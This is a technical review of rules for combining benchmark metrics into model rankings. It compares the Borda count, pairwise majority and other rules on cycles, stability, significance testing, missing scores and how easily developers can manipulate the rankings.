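The average hides large differences between kinds of metrics. The next table covers only sets of three metrics.

| Metrics | Consistent majority ranking | Single-peaked ballots |
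|---|---|---|
| Three versions of accuracy | 100% | 99.98% |
| Two versions of accuracy, and time or length | 99.94% | 82.39% |
| One version of accuracy, time and length | 80.84% | 39.79% |
| Random ballots | about 82% | 46.13% |

The 82% for random ballots follows from the sizes of the model sets. Three random ballots give a consistent majority ranking 94% of the time for three models, 83% for four and 68% for five.

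Two versions of accuracy rank the models almost identically, so they outvote any third metric and the result is close to a ranking by accuracy alone. Of the 20 sets of three metrics, 16 contain at least two versions of accuracy, so the high overall rate comes largely from near-copies of one metric. When accuracy is combined with time and length, inconsistent results are about as common as with random ballots. This weakens the argument that real metrics have enough structure to make pairwise majority safe, because people most need a rule for combining metrics when the metrics conflict.

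Larger fields also have more cycles. With three metrics, majority rankings were consistent 98.3% of the time for three models, 94.0% for five and 80.0% for nine. The figure for nine comes from a single set of models. Public leaderboards often list dozens of models.

Gordienko and colleagues give no comparable rate for reversals under the Borda count, so their results don't show which rule fails more often.

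### How structured ballots prevent cycles

Ballots are single-peaked if the systems can be ordered along a line so that each metric has a single peak. Gordienko and colleagues give an example with three models on MMLU's human aging subject.

| Model | Accuracy | Seconds | Output length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
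| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

Each metric has a different favourite, but the ballots are single-peaked when the models are in the order of the table. The model in the middle is never last on any metric, which is enough to rule out a cycle:

1. Call the three systems L, M and R, with M in the middle, and suppose there is a cycle in which L beats M, M beats R and R beats L.
2. Most ballots then put L above M. M is never last, so these ballots must read L, M, R.
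3. Most ballots therefore put L above R, which contradicts R beating L. The same argument excludes a cycle in the other direction.

The argument also covers larger fields, because with an odd number of metrics and no ties, any inconsistency there includes a cycle of three systems. In this example, the majority ranking puts the June version of GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and the November version third.

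However, accuracy and time rank these models in opposite orders, so output length decides every comparison. GPT-3.5's answers to the 223 test questions were only three bytes longer in total than the June version's. The ranking is consistent, but it depends on a difference no user would care about.

Gordienko and colleagues also test whether the ballots are group-separable, meaning that any set of three or more systems can be split into two groups such that each metric ranks one whole group above the other. The higher group can differ from metric to metric. The example table at the start has this structure because D is below the others on every metric, and A is either above both B and C or below both. With an odd number of metrics, group-separable ballots can't produce a majority cycle either.

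A third condition is that any two metrics disagree on how to order at most one pair of systems. This is realistic only for metrics that are nearly identical. Where the metrics included time or length, the condition held for all 57 subjects in 4.3% of the combinations of models and metrics.

They repeated the tests on two collections of classification datasets, PMLB and OpenML. The PMLB results cover six classifiers, scored on accuracy and two measures of robustness. The OpenML results cover seven classifiers, scored on accuracy, training time and test time.

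| Results | Consistent majority ranking | One system beats all others | Same for random ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (accuracy, time, length) | 81% | 84% | 89% |
| PMLB | 81% | 95% | 80% |
| OpenML | 50% | 76% | 76% |

None of the 80 OpenML datasets had single-peaked ballots, and only four had group-separable ones. Half of the 80 still gave a consistent majority ranking, which is possible because these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A Condorcet winner was as common on OpenML as it would be with random ballots, and much more common on PMLB, where the metrics measure related things.

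### Checking a table before choosing a rule

From these results, Gordienko and colleagues derive a procedure for choosing a model or reporting a ranking:

1. Turn each metric into a ballot and test the three conditions. If one of them guarantees a consistent majority ranking, use that ranking.
2. Otherwise, compute the majority results directly. If they form a ranking anyway, use it.
3. If they don't, look for a system that beats every other.
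4. If there is none, take the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. Choose from this shortlist by whatever matters most to the application, such as accuracy.

On OpenML, 40 of the 80 datasets gave a full ranking and another 21 had a single winner. For 18 of the remaining 19, the last step produced a shortlist smaller than the full field. That step doesn't narrow the field for the three language models on the formal logic questions, because all three are in the cycle and therefore on the shortlist.

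For a single table, one can skip the first step because the majority results are easy to compute. If they form a ranking, removing systems can't make it inconsistent. The structural conditions are more useful for explaining why a ranking is consistent and for judging whether it is likely to stay consistent when new systems are added.

Using the procedure also means assuming that pairwise majority is the better rule when it works. In the example table, A wins by pairwise majority, but that is no reason for someone who prefers the Borda winner, B, to switch to A.

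A majority ranking without cycles can still be unreliable, and Gordienko and colleagues also recommend checking how sensitive the result is to measurement error. They took the 3,825 cases where accuracy, time and length gave a consistent majority ranking and let each model's running time change by up to 5%. The winner was safe from such changes in 92% of cases and the full ranking in 81%. When they instead resampled the test questions and recalculated all three metrics, the winner stayed the same 87% of the time on average and the full ranking 76%.

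### Weaker versions of the same model

The Llama 2 example involves an unrelated model, but reversals are easier to predict when a developer enters several versions of one model, as Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*. They studied an earlier version of HELM, which ranked 37 models by mean win rate over 16 groups of tasks. The top two, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the table included a smaller model, Cohere Medium.

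Perlitz and colleagues illustrate the cause with two models on three tests. X scores 10, 10 and 10, while Y scores 12, 12 and 8, so Y wins by two tests to one. If a third model scores 9 on every test, X beats it three times and Y only twice, so X and Y tie at 4 points each. A fourth model scoring slightly below 9 on every test would put X ahead by 7 points to 6.

The added model is directly below X on every test, so it can only help X against Y, as W did in Brams and Fishburn's example. Developers often release a model in several sizes, and the smaller versions tend to have the same strengths as the largest but do slightly worse on everything. Perlitz and colleagues therefore argue that we should expect such reversals, but they report only one real example and don't count how many pairs would change places.

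Their second reason for calling HELM's rankings unreliable was that the order depends on the choice of tasks. When they repeatedly drew new sets of 16 task groups from the originals, leaving some out and repeating others, the ranking changed considerably. HELM had combined its 40 datasets into these groups before ranking the models, and giving each dataset its own ballot instead reduced the chance of a swap between neighbouring top models from 22% to 14%. The same problem affects any average over a small number of varied tasks, not just the Borda count.

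### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

If every task ranks the systems in the same order, the Borda count can't produce a reversal. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, examined whether benchmarks become less stable as their tasks disagree more. They measured the disagreement with a standard statistic, Kendall's coefficient of concordance, subtracted from 1. For m ballots and n systems,

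diversity = 1 − 12S / (m² × (n³ − n)),

where S is found by adding up each system's ranks, taking the difference between each total and the average total, and summing the squares. The result is 0 if all the ballots are identical and close to 1 if they are random. In the example table, the rank totals are 9, 8, 13 and 20, so S is 89 and the diversity is 0.29.

For benchmarks that use win rates, they measured stability by taking the top fifth of the models and searching for the group of lower-ranked models whose inclusion would change their order most. They recorded the share of pairs whose order reversed, and the largest change in any model's rank as a fraction of the largest possible change.

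Across 11 win-rate benchmarks, diversity had a correlation of 0.61 with the first measure and 0.50 with the second. In more than half of them, the largest move was at least 0.5. Seven of the 11 rank the same 26 image generators, so their top fifth is only five models, and a value of 0.5 means that one model moved two places. In the benchmarks with 67 language models, where the top fifth is 13 models, it would mean a move of six places. These figures are worst cases, because the models on a real leaderboard aren't chosen to cause as much disruption as possible.

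Zhang and Hardt give an example that combines this result with the effect of weaker versions. Three models rank X > Y > Z on four tasks, Y > Z > X on three and Z > X > Y on two, so X and Y tie with 10 Borda points each. If a fourth model is added that ranks directly below Y on every task, Y leads X by 19 points to 16.

For seven benchmarks that average scores, they instead calculated what would happen if random labels replaced some of the correct ones in each task. This moves the models' scores on a task closer together without changing their order, which has the same effect as giving the task less weight. The worst combination of these replacements reversed 11% of pairs on GLUE, a language benchmark with a diversity of 0.16, and 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82. Diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of reversed pairs and 0.77 with the largest move.

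The results for win rates and averages aren't comparable, because one test adds models and the other changes the task weights. The second test is also severe, since it allows almost all of a task's labels to be random, which nearly removes the task.

Diverse tasks are still useful despite the trade-off with stability. A benchmark made of 100 copies of one task would have a perfectly stable ranking but would be no more informative than that task alone. When model rankings differ greatly between tasks, the best model depends on which tasks a user cares about, and an unstable overall ranking is one sign of that.

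### Significance tests that depend on the field

Researchers often test whether differences in average rank could be due to chance. One common method is the mean-ranks test, also called the Nemenyi test. It declares two algorithms different if the gap between their average ranks is at least

z × √(n(n + 1)/(6m)),

where n is the number of algorithms, m is the number of datasets and z depends on how strict the test should be. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*, object that both the gap and the threshold depend on the other algorithms in the comparison.

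In the first example, X and Y each win on ten of 20 datasets by equal margins, so there is no evidence that either is better. Adding three algorithms that all rank between X and Y whenever Y wins, but never when X wins, widens the gap in average rank from 0 to 1.5. This exceeds the threshold of about 1.4, so Y is significantly better according to the test.

Including other algorithms can also make a test miss a real difference. In a second example, one algorithm is usually better than another on 20 datasets. A sign test, which only counts how often each one wins, detects this 94% of the time. If the table also contains three algorithms far better than both, the mean-ranks test detects it less than 5% of the time, because the extra algorithms raise the threshold for significance without changing the gap between the two mean ranks.

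Benavoli and colleagues then compared seven real classifiers on 54 datasets. For four of the 21 pairs, whether the difference was significant depended on which other classifiers they included. One of these pairs was naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and an improved version called hidden naive Bayes. When two of the other five classifiers were added to this pair, the difference was significant for seven of the ten possible choices, although the accuracies of the two methods did not change.

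They recommend tests that use only the two algorithms being compared, such as the sign test or the more powerful Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with a correction for the number of comparisons. The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0002 for the two versions of naive Bayes, regardless of which other algorithms were in the table. Switching tests prevents a claim about two algorithms from changing with the rest of the field, although the Borda ranking itself still depends on the field. *MARS* (2026), which proposes an alternative way to compare classifiers, still describes the Nemenyi test as "widely adopted".

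### Which results depend on older models

The HELM results for MMLU compare models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 2, and Perlitz and colleagues used even older ones, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the models. A weaker version that always ranks directly below a larger model from the same family will still help the larger model under the Borda count. Single-peaked ballots will still rule out cycles if the number of metrics is odd.

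The rates could easily be different today because they depend on how closely matched the models are and how strongly accuracy trades off against speed. Leading models now score close together on MMLU, so small errors and the rule for ties would probably affect the accuracy ballot more than they did in 2024. The change in how often cycles occur is hard to predict without repeating the analysis.

The more recent evidence is limited. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles among four models on one financial dataset, but one model clearly beat the other three, which made a cycle unlikely.

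*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examined a leaderboard that calculates Elo ratings from people's choices between pairs of answers. For 42% of the models, including or excluding a single other model was enough to move them up at least one place. Removing a model also removes data, so the paper compared the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen contests. For 38% of models, one rival had a larger effect than any of five random removals. Elo ratings give the Borda order only when every model has faced the same opponents on the same tasks, so these percentages don't carry over to a Borda count.

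## Comparisons of Borda with other aggregation rules on the same data

Changing the systems or metrics in a table shows how stable one rule is, but not whether another rule would do better. Several studies have therefore run the Borda count and other rules on the same results. The main difficulty is that a table of metrics doesn't include a correct ranking to compare against, as *Vote'n'Rank* acknowledges. Each study needs a substitute, and some substitutes favour certain rules by definition.

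### Closeness to the ballots

Colombo and colleagues use the Borda count as a fast approximation to the Kemeny ranking. Boehmer and colleagues measured how close the two are on ballots simulated with the Mallows model, in which each ballot is a noisy copy of one true order. They drew 10,000 sets of 100 ballots on ten candidates at each of eleven noise levels. The two rankings matched when all the ballots were identical. When the ballots were completely random, they ordered about a tenth of the candidate pairs differently on average, or four or five out of 45. The plurality ranking was much further from the Kemeny ranking.

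This test assumes that the Kemeny ranking is the right target. It is the best order if we count reversed pairs, but we could instead take the difference between a system's final place and its place on each ballot, square it, and add up the squares. Pavão, in *How to judge a competition*, cites a proof that the Borda count minimises this total. The reason is that

(place − rank)² = place² + rank² − 2 × place × rank.

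The first two terms have the same sum for every final order, so the best order is the one that maximizes the sum of place × rank. That order gives the worst places to the systems with the highest rank totals.

In the example table, each rule wins on its own measure.

| Final order | Reversed pairs | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (Kemeny) | 4 | 12 |
| B, A, C, D (Borda) | 5 | 10 |

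So which rule is better depends on whether putting a system two places too low is about twice as bad as putting it one place too low, or four times as bad, and closeness to the ballots can't determine that.

### Recovering a planted order

Colombo and colleagues simulated 20 systems, whose correct order they chose, on 20 tasks with 20 test items each. Every score was the system's true level plus random noise, and the true levels of neighbouring systems differed by an amount φ between 0 and 1. They then replaced the scores on some tasks with scores that followed the reverse order, and recorded how many tasks they had to corrupt before more than 75% of the pairs in the final ranking were in the wrong order. The three numbers in each row are for different values of φ.

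| Method | Corrupted tasks needed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Average of all scores | 2, 3, 5 |
| One Borda count over all items | 5, 7, 10 |
| Borda count within each task, then across tasks | 10, 11, 11 |

This result is weaker evidence for ranks than it looks, because the corrupted tasks also have a larger spread. The scores of neighbouring systems differ by 1 on a corrupted task and by φ on a sound one. If φ is 0.1, a corrupted task affects the average ten times as much as a sound one, so two corrupted tasks outweigh the other 18. If φ were 1, the average would keep the right order until about half the tasks were corrupted, as the two-level Borda count does.

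The spread also explains why the one-level count falls in between. On sound tasks with a small φ, noise makes the item ballots disagree and partly cancel out, while the ballots from corrupted tasks nearly all agree. The experiment therefore shows that averages are vulnerable to corrupted tasks with a large spread, but not that ranks are more robust to corrupted tasks in general.

In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) used two models to simulate ballots from a known order, with 100 voters each ranking ten of 100 items. Kemeny's rule came closest to the true order on ballots from the Mallows model. The second model, Plackett–Luce, fills a ballot from the top, choosing each next item with a probability proportional to its strength. On those ballots, the closest rule was the one that finds the most likely strengths under Plackett–Luce.

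Theory predicts both results, because each winning rule estimates the most likely order under the model that produced the data. Testing against a planted order is therefore fair only to the extent that real metrics have the same kinds of errors as the simulation.

### Agreement with averages on real leaderboards

Colombo and colleagues also compared the Borda count with the average score on three language benchmarks. The table below gives Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 when as many pairs agree as disagree, and −1 for reversed orders.

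| Benchmark | Systems | Kendall correlation | Systems in both top tens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 105 | 0.92 | 8 |
| SuperGLUE | 24 | 0.91 | 9 |
| XTREME | 15 | 0.82 | 9 |

A correlation of 0.92 means the two methods order about 4% of pairs differently, and 0.82 means about 9%. On each of the three benchmarks, both methods ranked the same system first. The largest change near the top was on XTREME, where the system with the third-best average came sixth in the Borda count.

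*Vote'n'Rank* reports much lower correlations between Borda and the average, 0.41 for 30 GLUE systems and 0.24 for 22 SuperGLUE systems. This seems to contradict Colombo and colleagues, but the SuperGLUE figure is inconsistent with other results in *Vote'n'Rank*. Both methods put the same five systems at the top and the same seven at the bottom, so they agree on at least 155 of the 231 pairs of systems, and the correlation can't be lower than 0.34. Either the calculation contains an error or the figure measures something other than agreement between the full rankings. The shared top and bottom groups fit the higher correlations from Colombo and colleagues better.

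The other rules in *Vote'n'Rank* depart further from the average. Besides Borda and plurality, the paper covers Copeland's rule, the choice of the Condorcet winner, and Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly removes the system with the lowest Borda total. The other three are:

- The Dowdall rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.
- The threshold rule chooses the system with the fewest last places and breaks ties by looking at the places above.
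- Minimax ranks systems by their worst head-to-head defeat.

On SuperGLUE, the Borda count was the only one of the eight rules to produce the same single winner as the average score. Copeland, plurality and Dowdall put the human baseline first. On GLUE, humans ranked fifteenth by average score, but plurality and Dowdall ranked them second because humans had the best results on several tasks. The Borda count gave the same top four as the average.

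This makes the Borda count a cautious replacement for the average on these benchmarks, where most metrics measure related abilities on similar scales. When metrics conflict, the way they are grouped can change the winner. *Vote'n'Rank* also compares seven small language models on performance, computational efficiency and social bias. DeBERTa performed best, but three ways of applying the Borda count to all the metrics put other models first. Counting every metric equally put two compressed models, DistilRoBERTa and DistilBERT, at the top, because there were four efficiency measures for each task. With weights of 40% for performance and 30% for each of the other groups, DistilBERT won. Ranking the models within each group first and then combining the three rankings with the same weights made ALBERT the winner.

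Colombo and colleagues found even larger effects of grouping on nine datasets of generated text and translations. On eight of the nine, the average, the one-level Borda count and the two-level Borda count each ranked a different system first. The correlations between the two Borda rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.28. These are surprisingly low, because both versions start from the same ballots and give more points to systems that beat more rivals. Two unrelated rankings would have a correlation near zero, so someone should reproduce this result before relying on it.

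### Stability when tasks or systems change

To test stability, Colombo and colleagues repeatedly ranked the systems on a random subset of tasks and compared each ranking with the one the same method produced on all tasks. The Borda rankings changed less than the rankings based on averages. This is useful to know for a benchmark that will add tasks, but it doesn't show which ranking was better, because even ranking systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

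*Vote'n'Rank* starts with two randomly chosen systems, adds the others one at a time, and counts how often the order of the first two changes. The table gives averages over 50 runs on GLUE.

| Rule | Changes of order | Tied systems, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 6 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 21 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 25 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 0 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 0 |

The average can't change because each system's score is independent of the others. Minimax is stable partly because it leaves most systems tied. Copeland's advantage over Borda is more convincing because Copeland separates most of the systems and still changes about a third as often.

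In *Judging competitions and benchmarks*, Pavao, Vaccaro and Guyon compared six rules on four sets of real results and one artificial set, each with 13 to 292 algorithms and 22 to 76 datasets. To simulate a change of competitors, they drew algorithms at random with replacement, so that some dropped out and others appeared more than once. Copeland was the most stable of the rules that compare algorithms with each other. Average rank did better than the mean and the median on every criterion except stability under a change of competitors.

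They found that the success rate, their name for the mean win rate, was very unstable when the competitors changed, although it normally gives the same order as average rank. This is probably because of how they treat ties. Drawing competitors with replacement creates exact copies, which tie with each other. Average rank counts a tie as half a win, but their success rate gives no credit for one, so it penalises every system that has a copy.

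The effect can change the winner in the example table. If B appears twice and ties count as half a point, each copy of B gets 14.5 points and A gets 14. If ties count as zero, each copy gets 12 points and A wins with 14. A leaderboard that lists the same model under two names could have this problem.

### Predicting results on new tasks

Pavao and colleagues compared the rules on five criteria, three of which have a winner by definition. No rule can beat the Borda count on the average rank of the system it puts first, Copeland on how often it puts a Condorcet winner first, or the mean and median on stability when competitors change. The other two criteria, stability when the tasks change and prediction of results on new tasks, are more informative.

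The prediction test ranked the algorithms on a random sample of tasks, drawn with replacement, and compared that ranking with the results on each task left out of the sample. The procedure was repeated 10,000 times. This test is closer to what most readers want from a benchmark, since they plan to use a system on tasks that aren't in it.

However, their measure of agreement favours the Borda count. They used Spearman's correlation, which depends on squared differences in rank, and ordering by average rank, as Borda does, gives the highest possible total correlation with the task rankings in the sample. Average rank still did no better than Copeland or a rule they call Relative Difference. They report similar results with Kendall's correlation, which compares the order of each pair.

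Relative Difference uses the sizes of the gaps. For metrics where higher is better, it compares systems u and v by averaging

(u − v)/(u + v)

over all tasks, and then averages the results over all rivals. If we reverse the subtraction where lower is better, A's leads over B in the example table are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.14 on the quality metrics, and its deficits are 0.43 on time and 0.50 on cost. B therefore wins clearly, although A is ahead on three metrics out of five.

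Relative Difference was also by far the most stable rule when the tasks changed. Pavao and colleagues trace this to a bias that favours systems with consistent scores when higher scores are better. In a test case with two pairs of exactly opposite judges, every other rule produced a complete tie, and its ranking changed drastically when one judge was removed. Relative Difference ranked the systems based on how much their scores varied, and mostly kept that order after the removal.

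Relative Difference uses magnitudes and was more stable than the Borda count, which complicates the case for ranks that Colombo and colleagues make. The weakness of plain averages may come from mixing scales rather than from using magnitudes. But stability that comes from a preference for consistent scores is only valuable to users who share that preference. Pavao and colleagues recommend Relative Difference overall, whereas Pavão's later guide recommends average rank, partly because it is simple to calculate and interpret.

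None of these tests measures how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing the top-ranked system for a new task. If that system is only a tenth of a percentage point less accurate than the best one, the ranking error hardly matters. A test that measured this loss in the original units would favour rules that use the magnitudes of the scores, so it wouldn't be neutral either.

### Choosing a rule by its consistency

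Berker and colleagues propose letting the data choose the rule. Their method, Aggregation by Consistency (AbC), has three steps:

1. Assign each ballot at random to one of two groups.
2. Apply every candidate rule to both groups separately. For each rule, count the pairs on which its two rankings disagree, with half a point for a pair that is tied in either ranking.
3. Repeat with new random splits and choose the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

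The penalty for ties prevents a rule from winning by leaving systems tied. The candidate rules must also treat all systems and all ballots equally, which excludes ranking systems alphabetically.

In the example table, the expected disagreement over all possible splits is 1.22 pairs out of six for the Borda count and 1.50 for Copeland's rule. AbC would therefore choose the Borda count, and B would win instead of A. With only five metrics, though, some groups contain one metric or none. Adding many near-copies of accuracy to the table could also lower the disagreement while adding little information, because both groups would usually contain several copies and produce similar rankings.

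One test used real peer reviews of proposals for the ALMA radio telescope, with 1,635 reviewers in one round and 1,729 in another each ranking ten proposals. The Borda count was about as consistent as the Plackett–Luce method and a list of points optimised for the data. Removing each proposal's best and worst rank before counting, as others had suggested, made the Borda rankings less consistent.

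Kemeny's rule did notably worse, which seems to conflict with Colombo and colleagues' view of it as the ideal. Two features of the test help to explain this. Berker and colleagues had to stop the search after 15 minutes per split and use the best ranking found by then. The ballots were also sparse. Ten proposals give 45 pairs per reviewer, so all 1,635 reviewers together compared at most 6% of the 1.3 million possible pairs, and each half of the data covered even less. Many very different orders could fit such ballots almost equally well. A benchmark that runs every system on every task doesn't have this problem, so the result is weak evidence of how Kemeny's rule performs on complete tables.

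On other data, the Borda count was less consistent than the other rules. In 27 seasons of Formula One results, the sport's more recent points systems gave clearly more consistent rankings than Borda did. In 21 of 25 US city elections, at least one rule produced no disagreement between the groups, but it wasn't the same rule each time.

Because AbC chooses the rule from the data, it may switch to a different rule when a system improves on one metric, and the new rule may rank that system lower, even when every candidate rule is monotonic. Berker and colleagues found that this was rare in their experiments, but on a public leaderboard such a drop would be hard to explain to a developer whose model had improved.

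### Fifteen schemes for text-embedding models

*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using results from the MTEB Multilingual leaderboard for nine kinds of task in five languages. Text-embedding models turn text into lists of numbers that a computer can search or compare. The study combines five ranking methods with three ways of setting weights, giving 15 schemes. The methods are a weighted sum, a method based on distance from an ideal result, one that balances the total against the worst result, and two versions of a pairwise method called PROMETHEE II.

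None of the 15 schemes is presented as a Borda count. But the simpler version of PROMETHEE II with equal weights gives the same order. It counts how many rivals a model beats on each dataset, subtracts the number that beat it, and averages over datasets. With n models, a Borda count with half points for ties gives

(n − 1 + wins − losses)/2

points on each dataset, so both methods rank the models by wins minus losses. The study doesn't report separately how this scheme compares with the other 14, so it shows how much the choice of scheme matters in general, not whether the Borda count is better.

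The choice of scheme mattered more for retrieval, where models search for relevant documents, than for classification. Correlations with the leaderboard's own ranking were 0.50–0.92 for retrieval and 0.93–0.97 for classification. In English, Qwen3-Embedding-8B was in the top ten for six of the nine tasks under most schemes, but for only two or three when the weights were based on how much the results change when a dataset is removed. Llama-embed-nemotron-8b was among the strongest models across tasks in all five languages.

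Gjorgjevikj and colleagues call a result robust to the choice of scheme when the schemes largely agree, but agreement isn't always evidence of robustness. For multilabel classification, each of the four languages with results had only one dataset. With one dataset and no ties, all 15 schemes rank the models by their scores on it, so their rankings must be identical. The study also lists bge-m3 as the most robust model for matching translated sentences in German and Spanish, although its rank there varied substantially between schemes.

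### Missing scores

Most of these comparisons assume that every system has a result on every task. When some results are missing, the simplest solution is to average the rest, but this rewards a system for having no results on the tasks where it would do badly.

One way to extend the Borda count is to average over all the places that a missing system could have taken:

1. Take a ballot that ranks only k of the n systems. List every complete ranking that keeps those k systems in the same order.
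2. Treat all these rankings as equally likely and give each system its average Borda points over them.
3. Add up the points from all the ballots as usual.

There is no need to write out the full list. A system in place r among the k ranked ones gets

(n + 1) × (k + 1 − r)/(k + 1) − 1

points, and each missing system gets (n − 1)/2, the average for the ballot.

Suppose A's cost is unknown in the example table. The dollars ballot then lists only B, C and D, in that order, and they get 2.75, 1.5 and 0.25 points. A gets 1.5 points, compared with 1 when its cost was known. The next table shows what happens if A's running time is also missing. Lower is better for average rank, and higher is better for the other two methods.

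| Missing results for A | Average available rank, A and B | Average available rescaled score, A and B | Extended Borda total, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 and 1.6 | 0.76 and 0.95 | 11 and 12 |
| Cost | 1.5 and 1.6 | 0.86 and 0.95 | 11.5 and 11.75 |
| Cost and time | 1.0 and 1.6 | 1.00 and 0.95 | 12 and 11.5 |

With one result missing, averaging the available ranks puts A first, while the extended Borda count keeps B narrowly ahead. With two missing, all three methods rank A first. The extended count assumes that a missing score would have been average. This is reasonable if the gaps are accidental, but not if a developer didn't publish the cost because it was high or if a model ran out of time. In such cases, giving failed runs a baseline's score, as Shchur and colleagues do, is harsher but makes more sense.

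Pairwise rules can instead skip any comparison in which one of the scores is missing. *Vote'n'Rank* tests this by deleting scores at random and measuring how much the order of the top seven changes. Copeland was the most stable method on GLUE and SuperGLUE, ahead of an average that filled the gaps with medians. On VALUE, a video-and-language benchmark with seven systems, Copeland and the average were about equally stable, and minimax was the least stable. The test didn't include the Borda count.

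Deleting scores at random also makes the problem easier than it usually is. On VALUE, the human baseline has results for only six of the 11 tasks. Humans are the Condorcet winner if the other five are skipped, but the table doesn't show whether they would still win on all 11.

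## Studies of how easily a ranking can be manipulated

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any reasonable voting rule for three or more candidates, some voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Metrics have no preferences to misreport, but developers who want their own models to win can change the ballots by training a model on the test data, or change the field by entering more models. The Borda count usually resists changes to the ballots better than its main rivals do, but it is more vulnerable to added models than several of them.

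### Training on test data as a form of bribery

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and three co-authors treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. Training a model on a task's test data is like paying a voter to move one candidate up the ballot without reordering the others, which election theorists call shift bribery. The price of bribing a voter is the same however far the candidate rises, so a developer who trains on a task's test data may as well aim for first place on that task.

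A known result about bribery therefore also applies to benchmarks. Finding the cheapest set of tasks that brings a model to first place is NP-hard under the Borda count, and under mean win rate if there are no ties. This gives little protection in practice, because a developer with a large budget can train on every task instead of finding the cheapest set. If all tasks cost the same, a fast method finds a set no larger than 1.5 times the minimum plus one task. Real leaderboards are also small enough to solve exactly. A laptop took about two hours to run all the calculations in the paper, which cover more than 4,500 models. The problem is NP-hard under pairwise majority too, so its hardness is no reason to prefer the Borda count to that rule.

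The smallest number of tasks a developer must train on to reach first place is more informative. A larger number makes cheating more expensive and easier to detect. Gordienko and her co-authors calculated this minimum for each of 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and for each of 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the median over all models and over the quarter with the highest average scores.

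| Rule | MMLU, all models | BBH, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BBH, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 6.5 (11%) | 9 (38%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 9.5 (17%) | 10 (42%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 18 (32%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 21 (37%) | 18 (75%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest rule to manipulate in every column. It is also the hardest on MMLU if we count test questions instead of subjects. Manipulating it requires 60% of the questions, compared with 16% for the arithmetic mean.

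### Why mean win rate is harder to top

Under the arithmetic mean, training on a set of tasks is enough when

sum of the score gains on those tasks ≥ m × (leader's mean score − target's mean score),

where m is the number of tasks. The best strategy is to start with the tasks that offer the largest gains. The condition for mean win rate has the same form, but the gain on a task is the rise in the target's win rate plus any fall in the rival's. The same set of tasks must also satisfy the condition against every rival.

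Averaging scores and averaging win rates differ mainly in how far above the leader's average a developer can push a model on each task. Suppose a model scores 0.50 on each of 24 tasks, the leader averages 0.75, and training raises the model's score on a task to 1. Each trained task adds 0.50 to the model's total, and it needs 24 × 0.25 = 6 to catch up, so 12 tasks are enough. Now suppose the model beats half the field on every task, the leader beats 95% of it on average, and training raises the model's win rate on a task to 100%. Each trained task again adds 0.50, but the model needs 24 × 0.45 = 10.8, which takes 22 tasks. It needs more tasks because a perfect win rate is only 0.05 above the leader's average, while a perfect score is 0.25 above it.

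Under the median score and pairwise majority, half of the tasks (rounded up) are always enough to manipulate the ranking. A model that is first on half of them at least ties with every rival head-to-head, regardless of its results on the rest. The Borda count gives no such guarantee. A loses first place in the example as a result, but the same property helps protect the ranking against a developer who has trained on half the benchmark.

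Suppose the five columns of the example table are tasks on which developers can train. Training on a task moves D from last to first on that task, which gives D 3 points and takes 1 from each rival. Three tasks are enough for D to win under pairwise majority, but under the Borda count D then only ties with B at 9 points and needs a fourth task to win outright. C, however, needs fewer tasks under the Borda count. Training on two quality tasks gives C 11 points to B's 10 and A's 9, while pairwise majority requires three tasks because B initially beats C on all five. Cases like C's were rare on BBH, where mean win rate required fewer tasks than pairwise majority for only 34 of the 4,507 models.

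### Assumptions behind the comparison

The calculation assumes that a model scores 1 on every task it has trained on, that its other results stay the same, and that no rival responds. In practice, leaked data may raise a score without bringing it to 1, and may lower scores on other tasks.

The assumption of a perfect score matters most for the comparison between rules. In the example with 24 tasks, suppose training raises a score only to 0.80, still enough to beat every rival. Each task then adds 0.30 to the total instead of 0.50, so manipulating the arithmetic mean requires training on 20 tasks instead of 12. Mean win rate still requires 22, because first place is worth the same at 0.80 as at 1. Much of mean win rate's advantage could therefore disappear if training on test data were less effective.

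*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* also includes a measure that adjusts for the size of the gains. For the arithmetic mean and mean win rate, it is roughly the number of tasks needed divided by the number needed if every task gave the average gain. On BBH, the median is 0.92 for mean win rate and 0.81 for the arithmetic mean. On MMLU, the medians are 0.90 and 0.57, respectively. Choosing the best tasks on BBH therefore reduces the number needed by about 8% under mean win rate and 19% under the arithmetic mean. This difference between the two methods is much smaller than in the raw counts.

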